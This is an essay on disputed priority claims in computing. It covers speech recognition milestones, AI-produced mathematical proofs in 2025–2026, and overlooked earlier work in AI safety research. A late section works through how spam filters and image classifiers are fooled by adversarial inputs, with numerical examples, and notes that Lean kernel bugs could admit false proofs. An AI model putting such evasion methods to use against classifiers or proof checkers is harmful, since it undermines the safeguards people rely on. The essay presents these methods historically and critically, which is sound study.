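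Jelinek's group had a 5,000-word dictation system, Tangora, in 1986. *Experiments with the Tangora 20,000 Word Speech Recognizer* (Averbuch, Bahl and colleagues, 1987) described a larger version that ran on a personal computer with extra processors. It used counts of three-word sequences to choose between words that sound the same, such as "four" and "for". Users first had to read 100 sentences aloud, which took about 20 minutes, and had to pause between words when dictating. The word error rate was 5.4%.

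The seven speakers in that test all belonged to the research group, and the sentences contained only words in Tangora's vocabulary. That 20,000-word vocabulary covered 97.6% of the words in the kind of business documents it was meant for, so the error rate would have been somewhat higher in real dictation. When the group tested the 5,000-word version on sentences in which 6.2% of the words were outside its vocabulary, the error rate was 10.2% rather than the 9% they expected, probably because each unknown word also caused errors in the words around it. Tangora was a research system, so it is not a candidate for the first product.

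Kurzweil's company did sell its systems, but accounts of them differ. The Advanced Technology Program, a US government programme that had funded the company, credits it in *Developing Continuous Speech Recognition Technology that Uses Natural Language Processing Commands* with the first 1,000-word recogniser in 1985 and the first 20,000-word one in 1987. Both required pauses between words. Bradstreet (1988), the company's president, claimed less in *In Recognition*, a letter to the *Los Angeles Times*, which listed the first commercial 1,000-word system and the first with 5,000 to 10,000 words. Bradstreet was complaining that the company had been overlooked and would hardly have left out a 20,000-word product, so the lower figure is more likely for what customers could use in early 1988. The 1987 software was also made for structured reports, in which a spoken phrase could call up a whole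 prepared passage.

Dragon's founders had a large-vocabulary system for personal computers by 1987. *Large vocabulary natural language speech recognition in software* (Baker and Baker, 1987) described it as a system for single users who paused between words. Its successor, DragonDictate, went on sale for $9,000. Tech Monitor reported that it could recognise 30,000 words once trained to the speaker's voice, and typed 35 words a minute. *Dragondictate (TM)-30k* (Baker, 1989) said that new users needed no training session, because the system had 16,000 words and phrases built in and adapted to the user during use. The two descriptions are compatible, but the 30,000 words were a limit that a user reached over time.

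Speech Technology's *Dragon Slays Robot* calls DragonDictate the first commercially available, large-vocabulary, general-purpose dictation system for personal computers, and says it needed pauses between words. "Commercially available" excludes Tangora, and "general purpose" excludes Kurzweil's report writer. Kurzweil's claim is limited only by "commercially marketed" and "large-vocabulary", so it depends on how many words count as a large vocabulary. If 1,000 words are enough, his company was probably first in 1985, but Dragon has the better claim if the product also had to transcribe any kind of text. In 1997 Dragon began selling a continuous dictation system that didn't need the pauses.

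One IBM claim would predate all of these if it described the same achievement. History of Information's *IBM Introduces Speech Recognition Technology Operating over Telephone Lines* quotes IBM as saying that by 1971 its engineers could talk by telephone, in a range of accents, to a computer that recognised about 5,000 words. This is hard to reconcile with the scientists who considered 1,000 words an ambitious target that same year, or with Tangora needing 20 minutes of training in 1987. IBM's description omits the error rate and how the engineers had to speak.

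The table sets out the conditions for each system. A dash marks something that the published claims leave out.

| System | Vocabulary | Speakers | Kind of speech | Word errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audrey, 1952 | 10 | One, with the circuit adjusted | Single digits | 1–3% |
| Shoebox, 1961–62 | 16 | – | Digits and commands | – |
| Harpy, 1976 | 1,011 | Five, after training | Connected, fixed grammar | 3% |
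| Kurzweil's report system, 1987 | 5,000–20,000 | – | Pauses between words | – |
| Tangora, 1987 | 20,000 | Seven, after training | Read, with pauses | 5.4% |
| DragonDictate, 1990 | Up to 30,000 | One user, adapting over time | Pauses between words | – |
| Microsoft, 2016 | 30,500 | 80 in two test sets | Telephone conversation | 5.8% and 11.0% |

### Human parity on the telephone

The last row of the table comes from *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016), which claimed that Microsoft's system had matched professional transcribers. The paper used two standard sets of recorded calls: Switchboard, in which strangers discuss an assigned topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like.

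Researchers had long cited 4% as the human error rate on such calls, but Xiong and colleagues traced this figure to a "personal communication" that no study supported. They measured the human error rate themselves by adding the test calls to the weekly batch that Microsoft sent to a transcription company. One person transcribed the audio and another corrected the transcript, and neither got any special instructions.

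IBM doubted the result and commissioned its own test, described in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). Three transcribers, chosen for their past work, each transcribed the calls, and a fourth checked the transcripts. The first pass took 12 to 14 times as long as the recordings, and the transcribers listened to everything three or four times.

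| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's transcribers | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers, after checking | 5.1–5.6% | 6.8–7.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Microsoft and IBM disagreed mainly about which human transcribers to compare their systems with. Microsoft's transcribers were doing routine work, while IBM's were taking great care. Both standards are reasonable, but matching Microsoft's does not amount to matching IBM's. On Switchboard, the choice of transcriber determines whether human or machine wins, since IBM's system beat the weakest of its three transcribers and lost to the other two. Microsoft's system beat its transcribers there by a tenth of a percentage point, or about 21 words in a test of 21,400. On CallHome, even IBM's weakest transcriber did much better than either firm's system. Saon and colleagues attributed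 most of the difference between the two firms' human figures to words that Microsoft's transcribers had left out.

Saon and colleagues called parity on CallHome "a distant dream", although their own system had the lowest error rate yet reported. They also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appear in the training recordings, so systems were tested mostly on voices they had been trained on. One IBM model had an error rate of 7.2% on Switchboard and between 9.6% and 12.7% on five other sets of calls.

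Later in 2017, Microsoft reached a 5.1% word error rate on Switchboard, the same as IBM's best transcriber. In its history of the subject, *Automatic speech recognition*, the company Sonix says that this matched "the professional transcribers who worked the same calls", but doesn't mention CallHome. Microsoft can defend "human parity on Switchboard" as a qualified first, but in the title of its 2016 paper it claimed parity in conversational speech, which is an inflated first.

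### Accents, noise and languages

The claim looked even weaker for speakers unlike those in the training data. In 2020 Allison Koenecke and colleagues at Stanford University tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with Americans. The average word error rate was 19% for white speakers and 35% for Black speakers.

Systems have improved a great deal since then, but their accuracy still depends on the conditions. Nvidia's Canary-Qwen, which led a public ranking of English recognisers in mid-2025, got about 1.6% of words wrong on clearly read audiobooks. It got about 10% wrong in recorded meetings and in earnings calls from companies around the world, where accents vary widely. When Nvidia added artificial noise to the audiobooks, the error rate rose to about 10% if the noise was as loud as the voice and to about 30% if it was louder.

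The range of languages has grown even faster. OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, handles nearly 100. In November 2025 Meta released a family of models for more than 1,600. Meta measured errors in letters instead of words, and reported a rate below 10% for 78% of the languages. Some 350 languages did not meet that level. Sonix advertises 99% accuracy in more than 54 languages. It may achieve that on clear recordings in well-studied languages, but a single figure cannot describe its accuracy across all those languages, accents and recordings.

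### Who brought neural networks to speech

Most of this progress came from neural networks, which people credit to different groups. Alex Waibel's time-delay network was recognising speech sounds in 1987. From the late 1980s, Hervé Bourlard and Nelson Morgan combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model. Their network estimated the probability of each hidden state given a short slice of sound. The Markov model requires the probability of the sound given the state, so they divided each estimate by how common the state is.

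Suppose the network gives "s" a probability of 0.6 and "z" 0.3, but "s" accounts for 6% of all slices and "z" for 2%. Dividing each probability by the sound's share of slices gives 10 for "s" and 15 for "z", so the audio is better evidence for "z". Without the division, the frequency of each sound would be counted twice, because the Markov model already accounts for it.

In 2006, Alex Graves and colleagues, working with Schmidhuber, developed a way to train a recurrent network to turn sound into a written sequence without a Markov model. This was difficult because a transcript gives the order of the letters but not when each one occurs. In their method, the network outputs a letter or a blank for each short slice of sound, and a rule merges repeated letters and then removes the blanks. With three slices, the five outputs that reduce to "at" are aat, att, at–, a–t and –at, where the dash is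 a blank. Training raises the total probability of all five, so nobody has to mark the timing. On a standard test of read American English, the method got about 31% of speech sounds wrong, compared with about 34% for a hybrid that used the same kind of network with a Markov model.

In 2012, Hinton and researchers from the University of Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM published the paper that changed the most minds, pooling their results with hybrids that had many hidden layers. On Switchboard, with the same 309 hours of training speech, the new hybrid cut the error rate from 27.4% to 18.5%. The older method needed about 2,000 hours to do as well. The four groups acknowledged that others had built hybrids some twenty years before, and wrote that the hardware and training methods of the time had not been good enough for deep ones. Bourlard and Morgan therefore have priority for the hybrid,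 although much of its influence came through the four groups' work.

Graves's influence took longer to appear. The systems behind the parity claims were still hybrids. Saon and colleagues improved theirs by adding information from a network trained by Graves's method, but then got the same gain without that network by giving their hybrid the same input data. They and Microsoft did use LSTM, the recurrent network from Schmidhuber's group. Xiong and colleagues wrote that such basic structures had been well known long before they came to dominate speech recognition. Google had already combined LSTM with Graves's method in its voice search in 2015. Whisper and many other recent systems also convert sound to text without a Markov model, though Whisper uses a Transformer and a different training method.

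## Mathematical firsts announced by AI companies in 2025 and 2026

People disputed the mathematical results that AI companies announced in 2025 and 2026, mostly over whether a result was new and who should get the credit. Mathematical claims should still be easier to judge than claims about speech recognition, because a correct proof is correct for everybody, while a recogniser's error rate depends on who is talking and which transcribers it is compared with. Two prominent claims from 2025 needed correcting or qualifying. The claims of 2026 were far more ambitious, and most have held up so far.

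### Ten problems that others had already solved

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left thousands of problems. Thomas Bloom, a British mathematician, runs a website that lists more than a thousand of them and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 the mathematicians Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney put thousands of queries to GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, and Sellke announced that they had found solutions to ten problems the site listed as open. Kevin Weil, a vice-president of OpenAI, then wrote in his own post that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others.

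GPT-5 had found the solutions in published papers. Bloom called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and explained that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. According to the Particle.news summary *OpenAI Retracts GPT-5 Erdős Breakthrough Claims After Backlash*, Weil's post was soon gone, and OpenAI researchers deleted or revised others and acknowledged that the model had located existing work. At OpenAI's competitors, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the episode embarrassing, and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, mocked it.

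Weil's claim was false as stated, but the mistake is easy to make. "Finding" a solution can mean working it out or looking it up, and someone who doesn't know how Bloom compiles the list could take "listed as open" to mean "unsolved".

The search was still useful. A problem can stay listed as open for decades because its solution appeared in another branch of mathematics, or in a language that few specialists read. Sébastien Bubeck, another OpenAI researcher, said that one of the ten solutions was a side remark in an old German paper. Nobody has time to read everything relevant to a thousand problems, and a mathematician who learns that one has already been solved can work on something else. Terence Tao, one of the best-known living mathematicians, was among those who thought the real lesson was how much AI could help with searching the literature. Schmidhuber has spent years searching by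 hand for earlier work on neural networks.

### Forty-eight multiplications

In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a system that uses language models to propose changes to a program and keeps the versions that score best on an automatic test. Its most famous result was a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. DeepMind described this as the first improvement in 56 years on Volker Strassen's method "in this setting".

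A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. To multiply two matrices, a computer combines each row of the first with each column of the second, multiplying the numbers pair by pair and adding the products. The product of two 4×4 matrices has 16 entries, and each takes four multiplications, so the ordinary method needs 64. In 1969 Strassen showed how to multiply 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method also works on 4×4 matrices if each is divided into four 2×2 blocks. It then takes seven multiplications of blocks, each of which takes seven multiplications of numbers, for a total of 49. AlphaEvolve's method needs 48.

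Other people had needed fewer than 49 since before Strassen's paper. In 1968 Shmuel Winograd pointed out that

a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) − a₁a₂ − b₁b₂.

With the row (1, 2) and the column (3, 4), for example, the right-hand side is 5 × 5 − 2 − 12 = 11, which is also 1 × 3 + 2 × 4. The formula has three multiplications where the ordinary method has two, but a₁a₂ involves only the row and b₁b₂ only the column, so the computer can compute each once and reuse it. For 4×4 matrices, the 16 entries take two multiplications each, the rows take eight more and the columns another eight. The total is 48, the same as AlphaEvolve's. Abraham Waksman refined the method in 1970 and reduced the total to 46.

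Winograd's and Waksman's methods only work if the order of a multiplication doesn't matter. Multiplying out (a₁ + b₂)(a₂ + b₁) produces b₂a₂, but the formula requires a₂b₂. These are equal for real and complex numbers but usually not for matrices, so the methods fail when the entries are themselves matrix blocks.

This limitation is serious because a fast 4×4 method is mainly useful for multiplying much larger matrices, where it is applied to blocks, then to the blocks within those blocks, and so on. AlphaEvolve's method works at every level because it never swaps the order of the factors. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, which take five levels, the ordinary method needs about 1,074 million multiplications, Strassen's 282 million and AlphaEvolve's 255 million.

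DeepMind's claim to a first is therefore true only of methods that do not rely on swapping the order of multiplication. In a footnote to its technical paper, the company acknowledges that methods with fewer than 49 multiplications exist but says they cannot be applied recursively. Most readers would have seen only the summary, and anyone who took "this setting" to mean 4×4 matrices of complex numbers would have been misled. Within weeks, Jean-Guillaume Dumas and two colleagues had a 48-multiplication version that works without complex numbers, so that qualification turned out to be unnecessary.

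Researchers had repeatedly improved on Strassen's method for very large matrices during those 56 years, though the figure could also suggest that nobody had. The number of steps needed to multiply two n×n matrices grows roughly as n to a power that is 3 for the ordinary method, about 2.81 for Strassen's and about 2.79 for AlphaEvolve's. Other methods, too cumbersome for practical use, had already reached about 2.37.

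In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the power to 9/4 (2.25). In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson noted that the proof was completely different from earlier ones. Seven weeks later OpenAI proved that no method can do better. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that the second result was the bigger shock, because he had not expected proving any such limit to be much easier than settling P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science.

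### The results of 2026

Anyone who concluded from the Erdős retraction that language models could only look things up was soon wrong. By May 2026, according to a timeline on Lean's website, a Google DeepMind system called AlphaProof Nexus had proved nine Erdős problems on its own. (Lean is a programming language for writing and checking proofs.)

On 20 May OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Erdős thought the maximum number of pairs grew only slightly faster than n, but the model found arrangements with more pairs than his conjecture allows. Quanta Magazine (2026) called this the first historically significant proof from an AI model. Historical significance is a matter of taste, but specialists largely agreed. Timothy Gowers of the University of Cambridge wrote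 that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. OpenAI had asked Gowers for the comment, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, but the same article quotes similar praise from Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto. Human mathematicians substantially improved on the model's result within weeks.

More followed in the summer. In *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*, Aaronson lists several of ten further problems that an OpenAI model had solved, including one on quantum games that a friend of his had worked on as a student.

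On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximations is as hard as some of the hardest problems in computing. Another manuscript proved that access to random numbers does not let a computer with very little memory solve more problems.

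The next day, OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had invalidated an argument in one, and with it a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had come with a computer-checked proof. OpenAI had withdrawn no others by the middle of November, but few people had read the manuscripts closely, so the low rate of known errors is weak evidence that those without checked proofs are correct.

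OpenAI also disclosed how many problems it had tried, which companies seldom do. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) puts the figure at about 4,000, so the model made progress on roughly one in eleven. Without that number, readers could have assumed that the model solves nearly every problem it tries. Outside researchers objected that OpenAI had kept the model private, so they could study its proofs but not run it on their own problems.

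The mathematicians advising OpenAI, including Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, had recommended the release. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, reports that they described it as "the beginning, not the completion". Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to Aaronson and had worked on the Unique Games Conjecture for many years, saw on the first evening that the work was unfinished. In messages that Aaronson published, she described a paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help", built on a bizarre new code unlike anything specialists had been trying. She added that the citations were often irrelevant and confusing.

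Bad citations do more harm than bad prose, which someone can rewrite later. Historians usually start with a proof's citations when they trace its ideas. If a model cites work it did not use and omits work it did, the published record of where the result came from will be wrong from the start, and nobody will be able to correct it by asking the author what he was reading at the time.

### What a computer-checked proof settles

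A mathematician or a model writing in Lean sets down both a statement and a proof in code, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones. If it does, the statement is true. But a reader still has to know what the statement is. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

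for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3 then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this statement is false. Lean still accepts it as a meaningful statement, but the kernel would reject any attempted proof. A subtler mistake might produce a statement that is true but easier to prove than the intended one.

About 45% of OpenAI's 722 papers came with Lean code. Of the 290 theorems with code, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which algebraists had been trying to prove since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, so a journalist who wrote that a computer had checked all 290 would be inflating the company's claim. Checking a statement can also be slow. In a recent formal proof of the classification of finite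 simple groups, a famous theorem about symmetry, the definitions behind the statement take up about 5,600 lines. The Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully.

The kernel can also contain mistakes. In August 2026 people using AI found bugs that could have let false proofs through. According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean's developers responded by strengthening the official kernel and adding four others, so that a false proof would have to get past several programs that different people wrote in different ways. Anthropic's models wrote one of them, called con-leche, together with a mathematical proof that it is consistent. Joachim Breitner, who supervised that work, says in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit such a bug unless someone told it to. A theorem with a short, familiar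 statement that passes several of these checkers is as certain as anything in mathematics, and more certain than the theorems in most papers in good journals.

Formally checking a proof does not show that the theorem is new. In 2026 Anthropic produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and the Xena post describes compiling it on a borrowed 96-core machine. The proof was an impressive piece of engineering, but Andrew Wiles had already proved the theorem in the 1990s. Lean would also have accepted the ten Erdős solutions from October 2025, regardless of who had found them first. Formal checking also cannot establish who had the ideas, a question raised by two of the biggest results of November 2026.

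### Two proofs in one day

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic released a proof of Valiant's conjecture, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP, and OpenAI released its own later the same day. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent of a matrix, whose formulas differ only in their signs. For a 2×2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. Even for larger matrices, a computer can find the determinant with a manageable number of additions and multiplications. Leslie Valiant conjectured in the late 1970s that the number needed for the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of the matrix's size, n.

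Both proofs show this, but Anthropic's gives a stronger bound. According to Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the minimum work grows like e raised to a constant times (log n)^(4/3) in Anthropic's proof and (log n)^(5/4) in OpenAI's. Any fixed power of n is e raised to a constant times log n, so both bounds eventually exceed it.

Anthropic was therefore first to publish, by hours, and had the better result. Nobody outside the companies knows which had a proof first. OpenAI may have finished days earlier and hurried its paper out when it saw Anthropic's, or it may have finished that afternoon. Aaronson thought the two arguments looked similar, at least on a first reading. This could be because both models had learned the ideas they needed from the same literature, which is how Merton explained simultaneous discoveries by people, or because one team had heard what the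 other was trying. Historians could decide between such explanations for Newton and Leibniz by reading their letters and notebooks. The companies presumably have much more detailed records, but they don't have to show them to anyone.

### Who proved the Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that the zeros of a certain function, apart from some obvious ones, all lie on a single line. If they do, the number of primes below any large number stays very close to a known estimate. Many mathematicians considered this the most important unsolved problem in their field. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the conjecture, "working with Claude", the company's AI model.

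Alpöge released a short letter instead of a conventional paper, along with 17.4 million lines of Lean, by the count in Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). On the day of the announcement, Yates warned in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that experts still had to check that the theorem in the code was Riemann's. They had done so by the next day, when two organisations behind Lean and its main library endorsed the proof, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Their endorsement covered Riemann's original conjecture. Alpöge's code also proves a generalised version.

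The fullest account of who did what is Alpöge's letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge says he set the direction, which was to combine two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem, and found the right setting in which to try them. After that, he says, Claude "far outpaced" him. He gives one example for specialists, which concerns a long chain of transformations. The argument is based on a method that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem, and the chain replaces one of that method's ingredients. Claude proposed that the chain's length be the square root of the size of the numbers under study.

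The letter also includes a timeline that begins on 6 October with one of OpenAI's results on Stepanov's method and ends on 16 November with the generalised proof. Anthropic's most famous result therefore builds partly on work by a competitor's model, as Alpöge acknowledged.

Alpöge's account credits Claude generously, but his employer sells Claude and so benefits from that credit. He also had a personal reason to stress his own part. These motives would bias his account in opposite directions, and it is specific enough to be believable. In it, he directed the work and Claude supplied much of the decisive mathematics. Joint credit seems right on that evidence. It would be wrong to say that Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided, or to treat it as merely a calculator that Alpöge used.

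Others divided the credit differently. In a statement quoted in Faisal's *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (2026), the Lean organisations refer to "Alpöge's proof" and congratulate only him. That article's headline credits Claude. Mowshowitz's title names both, with Claude first, while Breitner describes an AI-written proof that Alpöge published. The headline of AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) credits Anthropic. Each of these is defensible as shorthand, but someone who reads only one will get a different idea of what AI could do by itself in November 2026, depending on which one it is.

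Alessandro Maria Masullo had also been working on a separate proof, and a hurried announcement of his 940-page manuscript appeared on the same day as Alpöge's. Masullo himself says the manuscript has problems and is far from ready. If it is correct, he will have an independent proof but not priority.

### Prizes, rules and academic standards

The Riemann hypothesis is one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. Its rules were strict long before AI could prove anything. As Naru News' *What are the Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) explains, a solution must appear in a refereed journal or something equivalent, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians around the world must broadly accept it. Grigori Perelman put his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002, and the institute did not award him the prize until 2010. (He turned it down.)

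The institute responded to Alpöge's announcement in early December with its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), which calls the Riemann hypothesis the "most classical and compelling" of the seven. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the institute regards the proof as historic but says that formal verification isn't enough, because mathematicians also have to understand it. Reaching that understanding may take a while. Alpöge tried to produce a version for people to read, but Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that it ran to more than 250,000 pages and that Alpöge called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument enormously. If they do, they will have a fair claim to some of the credit, because they will have supplied what the institute says is missing.

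Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Riemann hypothesis largely for what it would teach them about prime numbers, and so far it has taught them little. This helps explain the institute's position, which can look stubborn because nobody seriously doubts the theorem. In every earlier case, a prize for settling the question and a prize for explaining the answer would have gone to the same person, but that may no longer be true.

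Other institutions have responded less precisely. Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) for the week of OpenAI's release also listed a cap on preprints at arXiv, where most mathematicians post papers before publication. A cap can protect readers and moderators from too many manuscripts, but it doesn't address missing citations. The Washington Post reports that more than 2,300 people signed the Leiden Declaration, a manifesto with guidelines for using AI in mathematics ethically and transparently. Mathematicians also run First Proof, a series of tests meant to establish independently what the models can do. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) welcome AI's help in putting mathematics into Lean but warn that a rushed effort would probably do lasting damage.

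The sharpest dispute has been over whether companies follow existing rules. In August 2026 mathematicians accused OpenAI of research misconduct over its latest results. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) quotes one of them, Francesco Fournier-Facio, as saying that OpenAI now takes full part in high-level research and "should be held to the same academic standards that we are". An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the results, already meets the standards expected of human mathematicians, and would make small updates to the paper that week, in line with normal practice.

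A paper posted on the same day as the two proofs of Valiant's conjecture shows that disclosing AI's role in a result need not be difficult. Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song gave a faster way to find the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects every point of a network, a problem Moshkovitz had once spent about two years on. They wrote that AI had "entirely generated" the main ideas, named the model and its settings, and said their own work was to verify the argument and then make it simpler and clearer.

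## Earlier work overlooked in AI safety research

When researchers overlook earlier work, its authors lose credit, and the field may lose time repeating experiments or mistakes that the earlier work describes. Critics have accused AI safety researchers of overlooking earlier work, partly because many of them came to machine learning recently and from other fields. Independent rediscovery is fairly easy to spot by comparing dates, but showing that it did any harm is much harder, because that requires evidence that people would have done better work if they had read more.

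### Spam filters and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model give a wrong answer. Many papers date the subject to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who reported in December 2013 that changes too small for people to notice could make a deep network mislabel a picture. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls this dating the field's "primary misconception" and traces the subject to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, followed by Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a filter while keeping the email readable. The publication dates support Biggio and Roli, although they had worked on such attacks themselves and so were also defending their own field's priority.

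The spam filters in these studies were linear, meaning they added up a weight for each word and blocked the email if the total passed a threshold. Suppose "pills" has a weight of 3, "cheap" 2 and "meeting" −1.5, and the threshold is 4. An email containing the first two words scores 5, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds "meeting", the score drops to 3.5 and the email gets through, though the reader still sees an offer of cheap pills. Misspelling "pills" also works, because the filter no longer adds the 3.

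Spammers did this in practice and kept adapting. In 2005 they began putting their text inside images. When filters started using OCR to extract the text, spammers covered the images with random noise.

Before 2013, security researchers knew that opponents react to a defence, so success against old attacks is weak evidence of success against new ones. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues classified attacks by whether the attacker tampers with the training data or only with the inputs to a finished system. Researchers had also shown that attackers who cannot see inside a classifier can train a substitute on similar data, find changes that fool the substitute, and try them on the real one. Biggio and Roli recommend simulating increasingly strong attacks before releasing a system, because the classifier that does best on ordinary inputs may do worse than others under attack.

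Szegedy's result was still new in an important way, because the altered pictures looked the same as the originals, whereas anyone can see an extra word in an email. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with much the same arithmetic that applies to spam filters. A colour picture of 224 by 224 dots contains about 150,000 numbers. If a linear classifier gives each of them a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01, then changing every number by 0.01, in whichever direction raises the classifier's total, adds about 15 to that total. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, the change to each dot is too small to see. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow's group argued that they behave similarly enough for small changes to add up. Their explanation supports Biggio and Roli's complaint that deep learning researchers were rediscovering known phenomena.

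Many of the defences that soon followed failed because their designers had not tested them against an attacker who knew how they worked. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences accepted at a leading conference and found that seven relied on obscuring the gradient that attackers normally use to find harmful changes. They adapted their attacks and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partly.

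Researchers repeated a known mistake, and a series of papers reported protection their systems did not have. It is less clear that ignorance of the spam studies caused this. Carlini and Wagner had published a similar warning about deep networks in 2017, so designers could have avoided the mistake without reading the spam studies. Spam researchers also had no strong defence to offer, since they were in an arms race of their own. Knowing the earlier work would probably have prevented some bad evaluations, but there is little reason to think it would have solved the problem.

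### Two communities with one subject

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of a neural network's internal computations. Safety researchers hope to use it to catch problems that a model's outputs do not reveal, such as an intention to deceive. Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term in 2020 to distinguish his work from saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most affect a network's answer. Saliency maps were the dominant interpretability method in computer vision, but researchers were increasingly sceptical of them.

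Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, accept that Olah's approach was new in computer vision. But in 2021 he and his colleagues, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, where others had been doing similar research since at least 2016. These researchers had held a popular workshop of their own since 2018. Saphra and Wiegreffe found that people now use "mechanistic" in four ways:

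- for research that finds the causes of a network's behaviour in its internal steps
- for any research that looks inside a network
- for whatever the community that grew up around Olah's work produces
- for all research on interpreting AI models, especially language models

Much of the argument over credit is about probing. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's internal activity. To find out whether a network represents tense, for example, they record its activity on a thousand sentences and train a probe to distinguish past from present tense. If the probe also works on new sentences, the network's activity contains information about tense.

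By 2019 language researchers knew that probes, classifiers trained to read information from a network's internal activity, could mislead them. A probe may learn the task by itself, so they also trained probes on arbitrary labels as a control. An accuracy of 95% means little if the probe reaches 90% on arbitrary labels. Even when the activity contains the information, the network may not use it, and researchers can find out only by changing the activity and watching the output. Saphra and Wiegreffe write that the methods of the newer mechanistic interpretability community inherit many of these criticisms.

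In activation patching, researchers copy part of a neural network's internal activity from one input to another and see whether the answer changes. In his popular guide to mechanistic interpretability, Neel Nanda, a leading figure in the field, attributed the technique to a 2022 paper, but Jesse Vig, Atticus Geiger and their colleagues had applied it to neural networks in 2020. In 2023 the language researcher Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again", referring to another technique for studying a network's internal activity.

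The two communities overlooked each other partly because they published in different places. Until mid-2023, the newcomers shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers, and some safety researchers opposed academic publication because they feared it would speed up the development of dangerous capabilities. Many language researchers did not know the newcomers existed. Saphra and Wiegreffe belong to the older community, which gives them an interest in the dispute, but they also credit the newcomers with making the subject popular.

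### Old ideas under new names

In February 2023, Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher at MIT, wrote in *EIS V Blind Spots in AI Safety Interpretability Research* that the safety community had "reinvented, reframed, or renamed" several lines of research. He had often heard its members advise junior researchers to start projects instead of spending much time on the literature.

Casper's most detailed example concerns neurons that respond to several unrelated things. The best-known one, in an image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah's group called such neurons polysemantic and explained them by superposition, the idea that a network can represent more concepts than it has neurons by letting their representations overlap.

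Superposition lets two neurons represent three concepts by giving each concept its own pattern of activity, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the first concept is present, the activity is (1, 0). Multiplying this by each pattern, number by number, and adding up the products gives scores of 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so only the first concept has a positive score. If all three are present, the patterns cancel out to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works best when concepts seldom occur together.

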